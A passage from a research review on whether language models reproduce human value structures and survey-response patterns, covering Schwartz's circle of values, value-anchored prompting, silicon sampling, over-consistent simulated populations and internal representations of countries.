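Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, applied this method to GPT-4, Gemini Pro, and two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, using five kinds of prompt. The plain one contained only the questionnaire's instructions. Three others told the model to answer as someone with a given title and surname, as someone with a given age, gender, job and hobby, or as a character the model had invented in two or three sentences. The fifth, which they call value anchoring, told the model to answer as a person who held one value, described with a phrase from a different questionnaire, such as "obeying all rules and laws".

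They ran each prompt 300 times at each of two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. For comparison, they used Schwartz and Cieciuch's data from 49 cultural groups. The table shows the mismatch at the higher temperature.

| Model | Plain | Name | Age, gender, job, hobby | Invented character | One value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
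| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Across both temperatures, the mismatch ranged from 0.42 to 0.92 with the plain prompt and from 0.10 to 0.23 with value anchoring. GPT-4's mismatch with the plain prompt was about as large as random scatter would produce. With that prompt, models either gave almost the same answers every time or gave inconsistent answers to portraits that measured the same value. The correlations therefore reflected little except noise, as they would if a researcher interviewed one person 300 times, so GPT-4's poor result doesn't show that it had failed to learn how values relate.

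The models did better on value priorities. For many combinations of model and prompt, the ranking of the nineteen values correlated above 0.8 with the human ranking. Nearly every society shares that ranking, so the departures from it are more interesting. Rozen and colleagues scored each value relative to the respondent's average rating. On this scale, tolerance of other people scores 0.37 in the human data. In all six models at the lower temperature, it scored 0.90 to 1.93 with value anchoring and 0.66 to 1.63 when the prompt gave only a name. All six also scored protecting nature higher than people do, and dominance over others lower. The simulated people are therefore more tolerant and less domineering than real ones, even without being prompted to be.

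### How naming one value moves the others

Value anchoring works because the model changes its answers about values the prompt doesn't mention. Rozen and colleagues showed this by lining up the scores from all the anchored runs so that the named value came first and the others followed in their order round the circle. The average curve looked like one cycle of a sine wave, with the named value highest, its neighbours also high, and the values on the far side of the circle lowest. The curves were similar for every model except the smaller Gemma.

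A model might play someone who values obeying rules, like one of the pharmacist's neighbours who think a daughter should come home when her parents ask. If the model follows this curve, it will also give that person high scores for tradition and security and low scores for stimulation and self-direction.

This habit alone is enough to produce the circle. Give each value an angle θ, and suppose that a character built around the value at angle α gives value j the score

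sⱼ = A cos(θⱼ − α)

where A is the height of the wave. If the characters are spread evenly round the circle, the correlation between values j and k across all of them is

r = cos(θⱼ − θₖ)

which is the rule Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle used as a strict test of the circle in people, with b₀ = 0 and b₁ = 1. A model that has learned which values go with a given value, and which conflict with it, will therefore produce the whole pattern once somebody asks it to play enough different characters.

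The simulated population is still unrealistic, because each member cares about one value above all, such as independence or obedience, and few real people are so single-minded.

### A larger test, with behaviour

In *Teaching Values to Machines*, a follow-up from May 2026, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera tried to make the population more realistic. They asked seven openly available models over five million questions in all, using an older questionnaire with 40 portraits and ten values. Each value prompt named a value and described it in a sentence. An earlier human study had found that about 53 percent of people have no single dominant value. The mix of characters that worked best on average gave each value its real share of the population and filled the remaining 53 percent with model runs with no value prompt.

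With this mix, the similarity scores ranged from 76.8 for GPT-OSS-20B to 88.4 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Each score is 1 minus the Procrustes mismatch, multiplied by 100, although the results table labels it a correlation. The mismatches were therefore about 0.12 to 0.23, close to those for value anchoring in 2024. Ten values scattered at random would score about 17. Giving all ten values equal shares lowered the average score by only about three points, so the pattern doesn't depend much on getting the population mix right. Newer and larger models did not reliably score higher. Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, scored 87.4, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.3.

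Yehudai and colleagues also tested whether values predict behaviour in the simulated people as they do in real ones. In one test, participants either keep 15 shekels or give them to a partner, in which case a charity also receives 15. In people, some values correlate with keeping the money and others with giving it away. The researchers computed the correlation between each value and each behaviour for the models and for people, then correlated the two sets of results.

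| Behaviour | People in the comparison | Average agreement across models |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping or giving money | 46 business students in Israel | 0.78 |
| Everyday actions | Adults and students in Italy, Poland, Russia and the United States | 0.73 |
| Personality | 246 psychology students in Israel | 0.64 |
| Choice of charitable cause | 1,318 donors in Australia and the United States | 0.45 |
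| Helping and sharing | 585 young adults in Italy | 0.39 |

The results vary widely between models. On helping and sharing, Qwen3-235B scored 0.60, while the smaller Llama 3 scored slightly below zero. The highest average agreement in the table is based on the weakest human data, a sample of 46 people, where chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.15. None of the comparison groups comes from Africa, Latin America, or southern or eastern Asia, so this part of the study can't show whether values and behaviour are related in the same way there.

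### Whether the prompt gives away the answer

Some of the agreement is automatic, because a model that has just been told it values obedience will give obedience a high score. The descriptions in the later study add even more agreement, since the one for conformity mentions politeness, obedience and self-discipline, and the questionnaire has portraits on similar themes. When Yehudai and colleagues gave a value's name without its description, the expected oppositions only partly appeared.

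But the circle also depends on all the other values, which the prompts don't mention. Prompts that name no value provide a better reply. Both Gemma models had mismatches of only 0.12 to 0.23 when given a name or a few personal details, about the same as GPT-4 with value anchoring. GPT-4 did equally well with characters it had invented. Gemini Pro, for example, invented a 25-year-old marketing manager who loved her career, her family and a challenge. That description hints at some of her values, but it doesn't mention tradition or obedience.

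The surnames came from five ethnic groups, so some of the variation between simulated people may reflect what the model associates with those groups. If a model makes everyone with certain surnames more traditional and less adventurous, this stereotype will produce a negative correlation between the two values that resembles the one found in people.

Another way to avoid naming a value is to show the model a completed questionnaire. Yehudai and colleagues used answers from a model that had been prompted with a value, then tested how models behaved after seeing them. Average agreement with people fell from 0.59 to 0.42. The larger Llama 3 and both GPT-OSS models did about as well as before, so they could infer from a respondent's ratings how that respondent was likely to act. Three other models fell below 0.20, including Qwen3-235B, the largest of the seven. Much of the match therefore depends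 on naming the value in the prompt, particularly in weaker models, but some models can work out the relations among values from indirect clues.

### Whether models have read the theory

A model could have learned Schwartz's questionnaires, scoring rules and circle of values from the many psychology papers that include them. It might then give the answers that his theory predicts for a traditional person, without having learned anything from how traditional people write.

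*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 21 models knew four well-known questionnaires, including the one with 40 portraits. The models scored an average of 0.94 out of 1 when matching items to the trait or value they measure. Advanced models could also choose answers that produced a required score. GPT-5 missed its target by an average of 0.1 points, while random answers would miss by about two.

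The 0.94 is weak evidence of memorization, because an educated person who had never heard of Schwartz could guess that a portrait of someone who looks after those close to her measures benevolence. Filling in a missing word is a better test of memory. The models supplied the missing key word in 39 percent of items on average, and GPT-5 did so in 79 percent, so the questionnaires were very probably in GPT-5's training data. When the models had to write out an item from its number alone, their versions were on average no closer to the original than a plain definition of the trait or value would be. Most models can apparently identify what the items are about but can't reproduce them word for word. Han and colleagues found some of the strongest contamination in the 40-portrait questionnaire, which Yehudai and colleagues used, but didn't test the 57-portrait questionnaire used for the 2024 results.

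*Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model could learn much of the circle without training on the theory. The researchers converted the wording of each of the 57 portraits into an embedding rather than simulating people. Almost every pair of portraits looked alike in the raw embeddings because they all have the same form, so the researchers subtracted the questionnaire's average embedding from each one. After that, portraits with opposed meanings had negative correlations. The similarities between values in these embeddings explained 55 percent of the variation in the similarities found in human data, and the resulting map of values resembled the one from 49 cultural groups.

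Much of the circle is therefore already contained in the meanings of the sentences. A model that has learned that following family customs conflicts with seeking new experiences can reproduce a good part of it from language alone. This supports the idea of implicit learning, but it makes a good match less impressive, because learning that two descriptions conflict is easier than learning how people who hold one of those values live. The remaining 45 percent may include the more informative part, such as which values people manage to combine even though the words suggest a conflict.

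### Values in models' own language

Researchers can avoid relying on published questionnaires by starting from what models write. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected text from many models and used other models to pick out opinions in it and name the values behind them. After removing duplicates, they had 123 values, including punctuality, teamwork and thrill-seeking. They wrote a new question about each in the style of a user asking for advice, such as whether to choose a career one loves or one that pays well. Then 33 models answered all the questions under 21 different prompts, another model scored the values in the answers, and a statistical procedure grouped values whose scores tended to rise and fall together.

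The result was five factors.

| Factor | Typical values | Strongest correlations with Schwartz's values |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | Benevolence 0.65 |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | Security −0.78; conformity −0.72; self-direction 0.60 |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | Security 0.62 |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity | Achievement 0.66 |
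| Rationality | Objectivity, evidence, logic | Universalism 0.47 |

The factors also formed a circle, with risk-taking opposite rule-following. So the conflict between openness and conservation, perhaps the best-supported part of Schwartz's theory, appears in free-form advice as well as in questionnaire ratings. Only rationality was weakly related to Schwartz's values, which Ye and colleagues take as a sign that models' values diverge from people's. But rationality may be a style of answering rather than a value, since developers train assistants to sound balanced and cite evidence whatever the topic.

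This evidence is not fully independent, because 20 of the 21 prompts were the value anchors from the 2024 study. The researchers had therefore already pushed the models toward and away from security and adventure before measuring how the two relate, and the main opposition might be weaker without those prompts. The five factors also don't fit the data well. They scored 0.68 on a standard index of fit, where researchers usually want at least 0.90. Schwartz's four broad groups scored 0.56 and his ten values 0.23, but the researchers had to assign the 123 values to his categories by the similarity of their names, which may have put his theory at a disadvantage.

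The results also depend on the method. Ye and colleagues reanalysed a study in which Biedma and colleagues had asked models to list the words that best represent their values. They counted words as related if they often appeared in the same list, and the resulting pattern mostly contradicted Schwartz's circle. A model's list of its own values evidently doesn't show the relations among values that appear when it plays different people.

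### Which society's pattern

The human map in the 2024 study pools 49 cultural groups. A model that matches it has the common pattern but may not have the particular pattern of Ghana or the Philippines, where the human data fit the common pattern poorly. Moderate flattening of the kind Strack and Dobewall found in poorer European countries would also barely change the Procrustes measure, since a circle squashed to half its width has a mismatch of only 0.10, the same as the best results for value anchoring. A model could therefore give everyone the clear, round pattern of a rich country with little effect on its score. To detect this, researchers would have to make separate maps for simulated Ghanaians and Austrians and compare each with the map of real people from that country.

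The common ranking also hides differences between societies. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) cites earlier human research in which cultures differed most in how strongly people endorse less popular values such as power. A model that ranks power last will agree with almost every society on its rank but miss how much more strongly some societies endorse it than others.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) compared how much importance models and people give to different values. The researchers sorted about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents into five types by their scores on Schwartz's ten values, then gave 106 models 242 questions from the survey in 625 contexts. The models formed tight clusters, mostly outside the range of any country's population. Most leading models were closest to the "Dynamic Challenger" type, which is high in stimulation, power and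 self-direction and includes only about a tenth of people.

This doesn't contradict the evidence for the circle, because a model's average scores can be far from human ones even when the correlations between values are right. But it conflicts with the earlier rankings. Stimulation ranked sixteenth of nineteen values for GPT-4 when Rozen and colleagues used value anchoring at the lower temperature, but first for every GPT model that Zhang and colleagues list. The model versions differ, but the scoring is a likelier explanation. Schwartz's questionnaire has portraits written to measure stimulation, whereas Zhang and colleagues had to decide which World Values Survey answers counted for or against it. Their measure of variety is also hard to interpret, because it compares how much a model's answers change between contexts with how much people differ from one another.

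A more basic problem is that a word like "stimulation" may not refer to the same thing in a model as in a person. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the unresolved questions in psychological testing of models. Valuing excitement predicts how a person spends her weekends, but for a model that hasn't been given a role to play, it may predict only how the model answers similar questions.

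### Where the pattern could come from

Rozen and colleagues say their models could have learned the circle in pretraining or post-training, and they offer an argument for pretraining. Earlier researchers who counted value-related words in newspapers and social media found values in the text but not necessarily the relations the theory predicts. One reason may be that a single article often presents both sides of a dilemma, so the words for opposed values appear together. A language model takes context into account, so it can learn that the mother in a story wants obedience while her daughter wants to leave.

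None of the main studies can test this argument, because they all used post-trained models. The embedding results support it somewhat. Developers train embedding models to compare the meanings of texts, not to be helpful assistants, and Pellert and colleagues still found much of the circle in them. Ordinary language therefore probably contains much of the pattern, though post-training could still explain how consistently an assistant applies it when playing a character.

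## Whether simulated populations vary and hold together like real ones

The circle describes broad values, such as tradition and stimulation. Opinions on particular issues are also correlated, and these correlations can differ between societies. To find out whether a model reproduces them, researchers have it answer a survey many times, usually as different people, and compare the simulated population with a real one.

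A simulated population can match the average answer to every question and still not resemble the real one. The table shows two invented societies of 100 people each. In both, half the people are religious, and half think mothers of young children should stay at home.

| | Society A | Society B |
|---|---|---|
| Religious, thinks mothers should stay at home | 40 | 10 |
| Religious, thinks mothers can go out to work | 10 | 40 |
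| Not religious, thinks mothers should stay at home | 10 | 40 |
| Not religious, thinks mothers can go out to work | 40 | 10 |

Suppose societies A and B have the same share of religious people and the same share of people who want mothers at home, but the correlation between the two is 0.6 in A and −0.6 in B. If a model meant to simulate A produced B's people instead, it would be wrong about who holds which opinion, but it would still get a perfect score on any measure that takes one question at a time, as most comparisons with national surveys do.

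In silicon sampling, the prompt describes a person, often with details copied from a real respondent, and the model answers as that person. Early results were encouraging. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of American survey respondents, and its political answers were correlated with one another in much the same way as the respondents' own.

### Comparing the links between answers

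Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, proposed a measure called the self-correlation distance. He computed the correlation between the answers to every pair of questions, first across the people in a country and then across repeated runs of a model. The distance is the overall size of the difference between the two sets of correlations:

distance = √ Σ (hᵢⱼ − mᵢⱼ)²

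Here hᵢⱼ is the correlation between questions i and j among people, mᵢⱼ is the same correlation among model runs, and the sum covers every pair. The published figures are far too small to be plain sums over thousands of pairs, so Libovický evidently rescaled them, and only comparisons between them are meaningful.

He gave 143 WVS questions to four open models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each run was one conversation covering the whole questionnaire. The table compares the models with Americans. The gap in averages is the mean squared difference between the model's average answers and people's, with every answer rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

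| Model | How it answered | Gap in averages, most probable answer | Gap in averages, sampled answers | Strength of links | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Number only | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3 | Step by step | 0.088 | 0.059 | 1.70 | 1.29 |
| Mistral | Number only | 0.094 | 0.041 | 1.77 | 1.17 |
| Mistral | Step by step | 0.188 | 0.022 | 2.80 | 1.62 |
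| EuroLLM | Number only | 0.165 | 0.059 | 2.55 | 1.56 |
| EuroLLM | Step by step | 0.130 | 0.125 | 2.97 | 1.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Number only | 0.082 | 0.074 | 3.33 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Step by step | 0.199 | 0.062 | 1.52 | 1.25 |

Mistral came closest to American averages, with a gap of 0.022, or roughly 1.3 points on a ten-point question. Western countries differ from one another by about as much. But Mistral's self-correlation distance from Americans, which compares how answers to different questions correlate, was 1.62. The distances between real populations ranged from 0.64 (China and Iran) to 0.95 (the United States and Iran). All the models in the table were further from Americans on this measure than Iranians are.

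Mistral's links were also too strong, at 2.80 compared with about 1.66 for people. The links in Llama's step-by-step answers were almost exactly as strong as people's, but their distance was still 1.29, so Llama was linking the wrong questions.

The results also depend on how researchers extract an answer. Greedy decoding always picks the model's most probable next word, so the answer is the same every time. Sampling, which chatbots normally use, draws words at random according to their probabilities. Greedy decoding put the model further from American averages than sampling did in all eight rows. By Libovický's count, most earlier studies drew only one to ten samples, while stable averages needed about 100. He lists Tao and colleagues' map of OpenAI models among the studies that used greedy decoding, which may explain part of the distance they found between models and countries.

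Asking models to reason step by step before answering brought sampled averages closer to Americans' for three models but moved EuroLLM's further away. It also increased the self-correlation distance for every model except Qwen. Across all the languages and countries tested, setups with more accurate averages tended to have less accurate links (a correlation of −0.39), so choosing the prompt with the best averages may produce a worse simulation.

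These runs had no assigned age, religion or country. Libovický counts each conversation as one respondent, on the theory that a language model contains many possible speakers. But differences between runs with the same prompt start with random word choices. The model could also see its earlier answers, which may have made it more consistent. Giving the model different people to play is a fairer test.

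### Personas and fine-tuning

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) used Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to simulate ten groups, including Germans, Latin Americans, women and conservatives. They either told the model which group to speak for or used versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned on Reddit forums where members of the group answer questions. Fine-tuning brought the model's answers to individual WVS questions closer to those of real group members for all ten groups, and it helped more than prompting did for eight.

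Neither method reproduced the correlations between questions found in the human data. Agreement with those correlations was only 0.158 for prompting and 0.090 for fine-tuning, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the human data. When Williams and colleagues combined the questions into 12 broad topics, agreement rose to 0.240 for prompting and fell to about zero for fine-tuning.

These correlations are across ten group averages, not individuals. The result therefore shows that the model failed to reproduce how opinions rise and fall together from group to group. It provides little evidence about whether a single simulated German holds a believable set of views.

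### Larger models and over-consistent answers

Larger models don't solve the problem. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) tested three recent models by giving them the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real American respondents. The table shows results for one of the paper's three surveys, the one on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. Each figure is the model's value divided by the value for real people, so 1 is a match.

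| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between opinions on unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of opinion within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the three models, did worst on every measure. This may be partly because it answered all the questions for each simulated person at once, but the other two models erred in the same direction. Nearly everyone in the simulated public holds a consistent ideology, whereas the political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue and that only the politically engaged are ideologically consistent.

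If the pharmacist's daughter asked a model to play her neighbours, the devout ones would all want her to come home and would also agree about taxes, nurseries and the police. Devout people on a real street would disagree more. One of them, for example, might have run her own shop for thirty years and think the daughter should go.

Common remedies, such as making answers more random or telling the model that people hold mixed views, weakened the links mainly by making each simulated person erratic. Real people who answered the same questions ten days apart switched sides 8.1 percent of the time, while Qwen's simulated people switched 14.9 to 18.1 percent of the time with these remedies.

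Bang and colleagues did better by giving each person stable quirks, such as a Democrat who is more conservative than most Democrats on climate. With Qwen, the correlation between unrelated opinions was then 1.10 times the human one, and individuals were still about as steady as real people. But the researchers generated the quirks themselves and wrote them into the prompts, so the improvement doesn't show that the model had already learned how Americans deviate from their parties.

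Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested nine recent models in *Artificial Societies Benchmark* and found a different kind of over-consistency. Their company sells simulated audiences, so they have little reason to exaggerate the models' failures. When a personality questionnaire repeated an item word for word, people gave the same answer about 73 percent of the time, while seven of the nine models did so more often, up to 99 percent for Gemma. When a question was reworded without changing its meaning, people gave consistent answers about 85 percent of the time, while eight models did so every time.

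That seems to contradict Röttger and colleagues, who found that models often reversed their answers after a small change of wording. They tested models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be steadier. But a model can give steady answers that contradict each other. Llama 4 Scout repeated its answers 93 percent of the time but endorsed opposite descriptions of the same person's character 21 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for people.

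*Can large language models predict associations among human attitudes?* (Ana Ma and Derek Powell, 2025) reports a more favourable result. According to Bang and colleagues' summary, models predict the average links between pairs of attitudes fairly well. Models can do this and still fail at simulation, because the two tasks are different. A model may correctly predict that religious people are somewhat more likely to want mothers to stay at home, yet give that view to almost every religious character it simulates. Models were also better at predicting how a Jordanian would answer than at answering in the role of one.

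### One assumption for each country

If a model knows how opinions vary within a country, more detail about a person should help it guess that person's opinions. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) tested this on versions of Qwen and Llama with seven to eight billion parameters, using 42 questions and the profiles of 685 European Social Survey respondents in each of 30 countries.

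Given only a person's gender, age and year of birth, Qwen produced country averages that were unrelated to the real ones (a median correlation of −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52. Adding education, income, politics, household and other details did not consistently improve it.

Within countries, the simulated answers barely correlated with those of the real individuals, with a median correlation of at most 0.028. A simple statistical model using five demographic facts reached 0.210, though no model should be expected to come near 1, because a profile can't determine a person's opinions. When Wang repeated one of the simulations, 95 percent of the variation within countries came from random differences between runs, so Qwen was in effect producing one typical answer for Poles and another for Swedes, with noise around each.

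Some of the error came from the answer format. Most questions gave the model a range of numbers without explaining what the ends meant, and Qwen ranked countries almost backwards on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Labeling the ends of the scale largely corrected such reversals. On the 22 questions where Wang tried this, the match with individuals rose from 0.010 to 0.079, still well below 0.210.

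Commercial models may preserve more of the structure of real populations. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) tested four, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, by having them answer questions about artificial intelligence as respondents from across the European Union. Some of the simulated samples kept much of the real ordering of age and education groups, meaningful differences between countries, and a good part of the ranking of which characteristics best predict opinion. The simulated answers again matched those of individuals imperfectly. Questions about concrete uses of AI at work were the hardest, although there is presumably plenty of text about them.

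### A statistical rival in Lithuania

Lithuanian has fewer than three million native speakers, so a Lithuanian survey tests models outside the populations that wrote most of their training data. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used answers from 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 questions about organisational change, engagement with work and job performance. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees and scored the results from 0 to 1. The score combined the spread of answers, the links between them, the reliability of the scales, differences between groups, and whether attitudes to change were related to performance through engagement.

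The best model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.81, while the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89. A Gaussian copula, a statistical program that copies the spread of each answer and the correlations between answers without processing language, did about as well as MiniMax M3, scoring 0.82. The comparison wasn't equal, because the copula learned from the real answers of the other 163 employees, while the language models had only profiles. General ability didn't help the models much, since GPT-5.5 scored 0.61, near the bottom.

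The models reproduced some group differences fairly well. Changing a profile from non-manager to manager, or the reverse, shifted the answers by an average of 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. Changing the gender shifted them by only 0.06, and the human data showed no clear gender difference. On these questions, at least, the models didn't exaggerate group stereotypes much.

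Correlations between the simulated answers followed roughly the same pattern as in the human data but were too strong. For the best models, agreement with the human pattern was about 0.81, far better than in the WVS study by Williams and colleagues. One likely reason is that many of the questions belong to short scales about one subject, so their wording alone suggests which answers go together. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a follow-up on the same data, reports a median average correlation between questions of 0.36 for language models and 0.22 for the employees. By a standard test, 67 percent of the pairs of traits in the simulated data were too similar to count as separate, compared with 33 percent in the human data. The simulated employees also showed significant indirect effects on four of seven paths where the real employees showed none.

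### Why better alignment can flatten a population

Training a model on survey answers can make its answers match individual people's more often while varying less. Suppose 60 percent of a country's people agree with a statement and 40 percent disagree. A model that gives its simulated people answers at random in those proportions will match the real person 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that always agrees will match 60 percent of the time, so it scores higher on individual matches even though it never gives the minority's answer.

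Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found this pattern in six small models that they fine-tuned on WVS answers from 14 countries, including Nigeria, Jordan and Bolivia. The models' similarity to real respondents rose by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. Diversity, the average difference between the answers of people from different countries, was 37.9 for real people and 17.5 to 31.2 for the original models. After fine-tuning, it fell below 11 for all six.

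The fine-tuned models concentrated on the most popular answer to how often people attend religious services, though only 39 percent of people had chosen it. So a model's cultural alignment score may rise because it has learned to give one common answer for everybody, rather than because it has learned how Nigerians differ from Jordanians.

Training on each respondent's answers together, rather than separately, might avoid this. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) describes a system that first learns how a group answers each question. It then trains on each respondent's linked answers, so that a simulated person's earlier answers influence their later ones.

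### Whether a group shares one set of answers

Variation is not always what a simulation should aim for, since some beliefs really are close to universal within a society. Cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists developed in the 1980s, tests whether a group shares one set of answers when no outsider knows what the right answers are. Researchers first measure how closely each pair of people agree across many questions. If everyone draws on the same shared beliefs, the agreement between two people should depend only on how well each knows them:

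agreement between i and j ≈ cᵢ × cⱼ

where c is a person's "cultural competence", from 0 to 1. Two people with competences of 0.9 and 0.5 should agree at about 0.45. When this rule holds, a single pattern explains most of the agreement in the group. When the group contains rival camps, it doesn't. The method also estimates the shared answers, giving more weight to people with higher competence. Competence here means closeness to the group's consensus, so a dissenter who understands her society perfectly will still score low.

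*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applied the theory to ten models, ten countries and 12 WVS topics. Five of the countries, such as Malaysia and Peru, are ethnically diverse, and the other five, such as Japan and Armenia, are more homogeneous. In the table, a positive difference in strength means the models agreed with one another more than the country's people did.

| Topic | Shared answers that match, diverse countries (%) | Shared answers that match, homogeneous countries (%) | Difference in strength, diverse | Difference in strength, homogeneous |
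|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100 | 80 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Corruption | 80 | 88 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Science and technology | 36 | 48 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44 | 36 | −0.03 | −0.31 |

On religion and corruption, the models gave the answers that people shared, but agreed on them more strongly than people did. This is weaker evidence of flattening than it looks, because the simulated group was ten models, each answering six versions of a prompt about the country. Their answers are more like sixty estimates of national opinion than the views of sixty citizens, and estimates of the same thing should agree more than citizens do. That doesn't explain why, on science and technology, the models agreed on answers that mostly weren't the people's.

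### How the circle can be right when the details are wrong

Models can fail in these ways and still succeed on Schwartz's circle because the circle is a much coarser test. Its 19 values form 171 pairs, compared with 10,153 for the 143 questions in Libovický's study, and averaging three portraits to score each value removes much of the detail. Pellert and colleagues also found that the wording of the portraits reveals much of the circle, whereas the meaning of "religious" doesn't determine what a believer thinks about working mothers. That depends on what the local clergy teach, whether families can live on one wage, and who looks after the children.

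The circle test also does not detect exaggeration. In the earlier example with four values, neighbours had a correlation of 0 and opposites −1, which gave a square map. If opposites had a correlation of only −0.5 among real people, their map would be a smaller square. Procrustes analysis resizes the maps before comparing them, so the mismatch would be zero even though the model had doubled the strength of the conflict. A simulated population made up mostly of single-minded traditionalists and adventurers can therefore pass, even though most real people are a mix of the two.

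This matters most where the human pattern is weak. Strack and Dobewall, for example, found it much weaker in Romania than in Austria. A model that makes everyone consistent would probably give Romanians a value structure almost as clear as the Austrians' and so be less accurate for Romania than for Austria, even if it reproduced both countries' averages perfectly.

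## How countries and values are represented inside models

A simulated population can be inaccurate because the model lacks information about a society, or because it has the information but doesn't use it. The answers may look the same either way. To tell these cases apart, researchers examine the numbers a model computes before it writes anything.

A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers, usually a few dozen. After each layer, the model's internal state at each word is a list of several thousand numbers that reflects that word and the text before it. Researchers can fit a simple formula, called a probe, to predict something from this state, such as which country a sentence is about. If the probe works on new examples, the state contains that information, even if the model's answer doesn't show it.

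In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) had openly available models complete sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was", then compared the answers with estimates from a probe of their internal states. For common statistics like population, the written answers were at least as good as the probe's estimates. For rarer ones, such as the share of mortgages seriously overdue, the probe did much better, while the written answers clustered on a few values. But the researchers fitted the probe to real statistics, so it may combine clues in a way the models never do, and its success shows only that the models hold the information, not that they use it.

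### Distances between countries

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, looked for similarities between countries inside three models: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Qwen 3.5 (27 billion). They used 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries, each based on a norm in the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to national customs. In one situation, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the model must advise the host what to do with it. According to the guide, the host should open it later.

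The researchers named the country in each prompt and recorded the internal state just before the answer began. They averaged the states for each country and subtracted the average for all 75, which left a list of numbers, v, describing how that country differed from the rest. The distance between countries j and k is

d(j, k) = 1 − cos(vⱼ, vₖ)

which is 0 when both differ from the average in the same direction and 2 when they differ in opposite directions.

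The researchers also used the World Values Survey (WVS) to calculate distances between the same countries' populations. They based these distances on average answers to 33 questions on subjects such as family, religion, authority and trust, plus the two axes of Inglehart and Welzel's map. The survey covered 43 of the 75 countries, which gives 903 pairs. They then checked whether pairs that were close in the survey were also close in the model.

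Neighbouring countries tend to have similar values, so even if a model had learned only a map of the world, its distances between countries would correlate somewhat with the distances between their survey answers. Survey distance correlated at 0.25 with geographic distance alone and at 0.28 with being in different world regions. To remove this effect, the researchers predicted both the model distances and the survey distances from geographic distance, region and subregion, then correlated the errors of the two predictions. If these errors correlate positively, countries with more similar survey answers are also closer in the model, even after allowing for their locations.

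| Model | Layer chosen in advance | Same layer, geography removed | Best layer | Best layer, geography removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The best-layer figures overstate how well the models do, because the researchers chose those layers after seeing the results. At the layers chosen in advance, Gemma did only slightly better than the map, and only Qwen did much better. Still, the correlation was positive at every layer they sampled in all three models. The 903 pairs are not independent, since each country appears in 42 of them, so the researchers shuffled the country labels 2,000 times and found that correlations this high would almost never arise by chance.

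### A map made from answers

Some studies of "value representations" don't look inside the model. *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models* (Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced UniVaR. The method uses only models' answers, so it can include commercial models whose internal states are private.

The researchers wrote 4,296 questions about 87 values, added paraphrases, and collected answers from 15 models in 25 languages, though not every model covered every language. They translated all the answers into English so that the answers could not be identified by the language they were written in. They then trained a separate program to turn each set of answers into a list of numbers, so that two lists would be similar if their answers came from the same model in the same language, and different otherwise.

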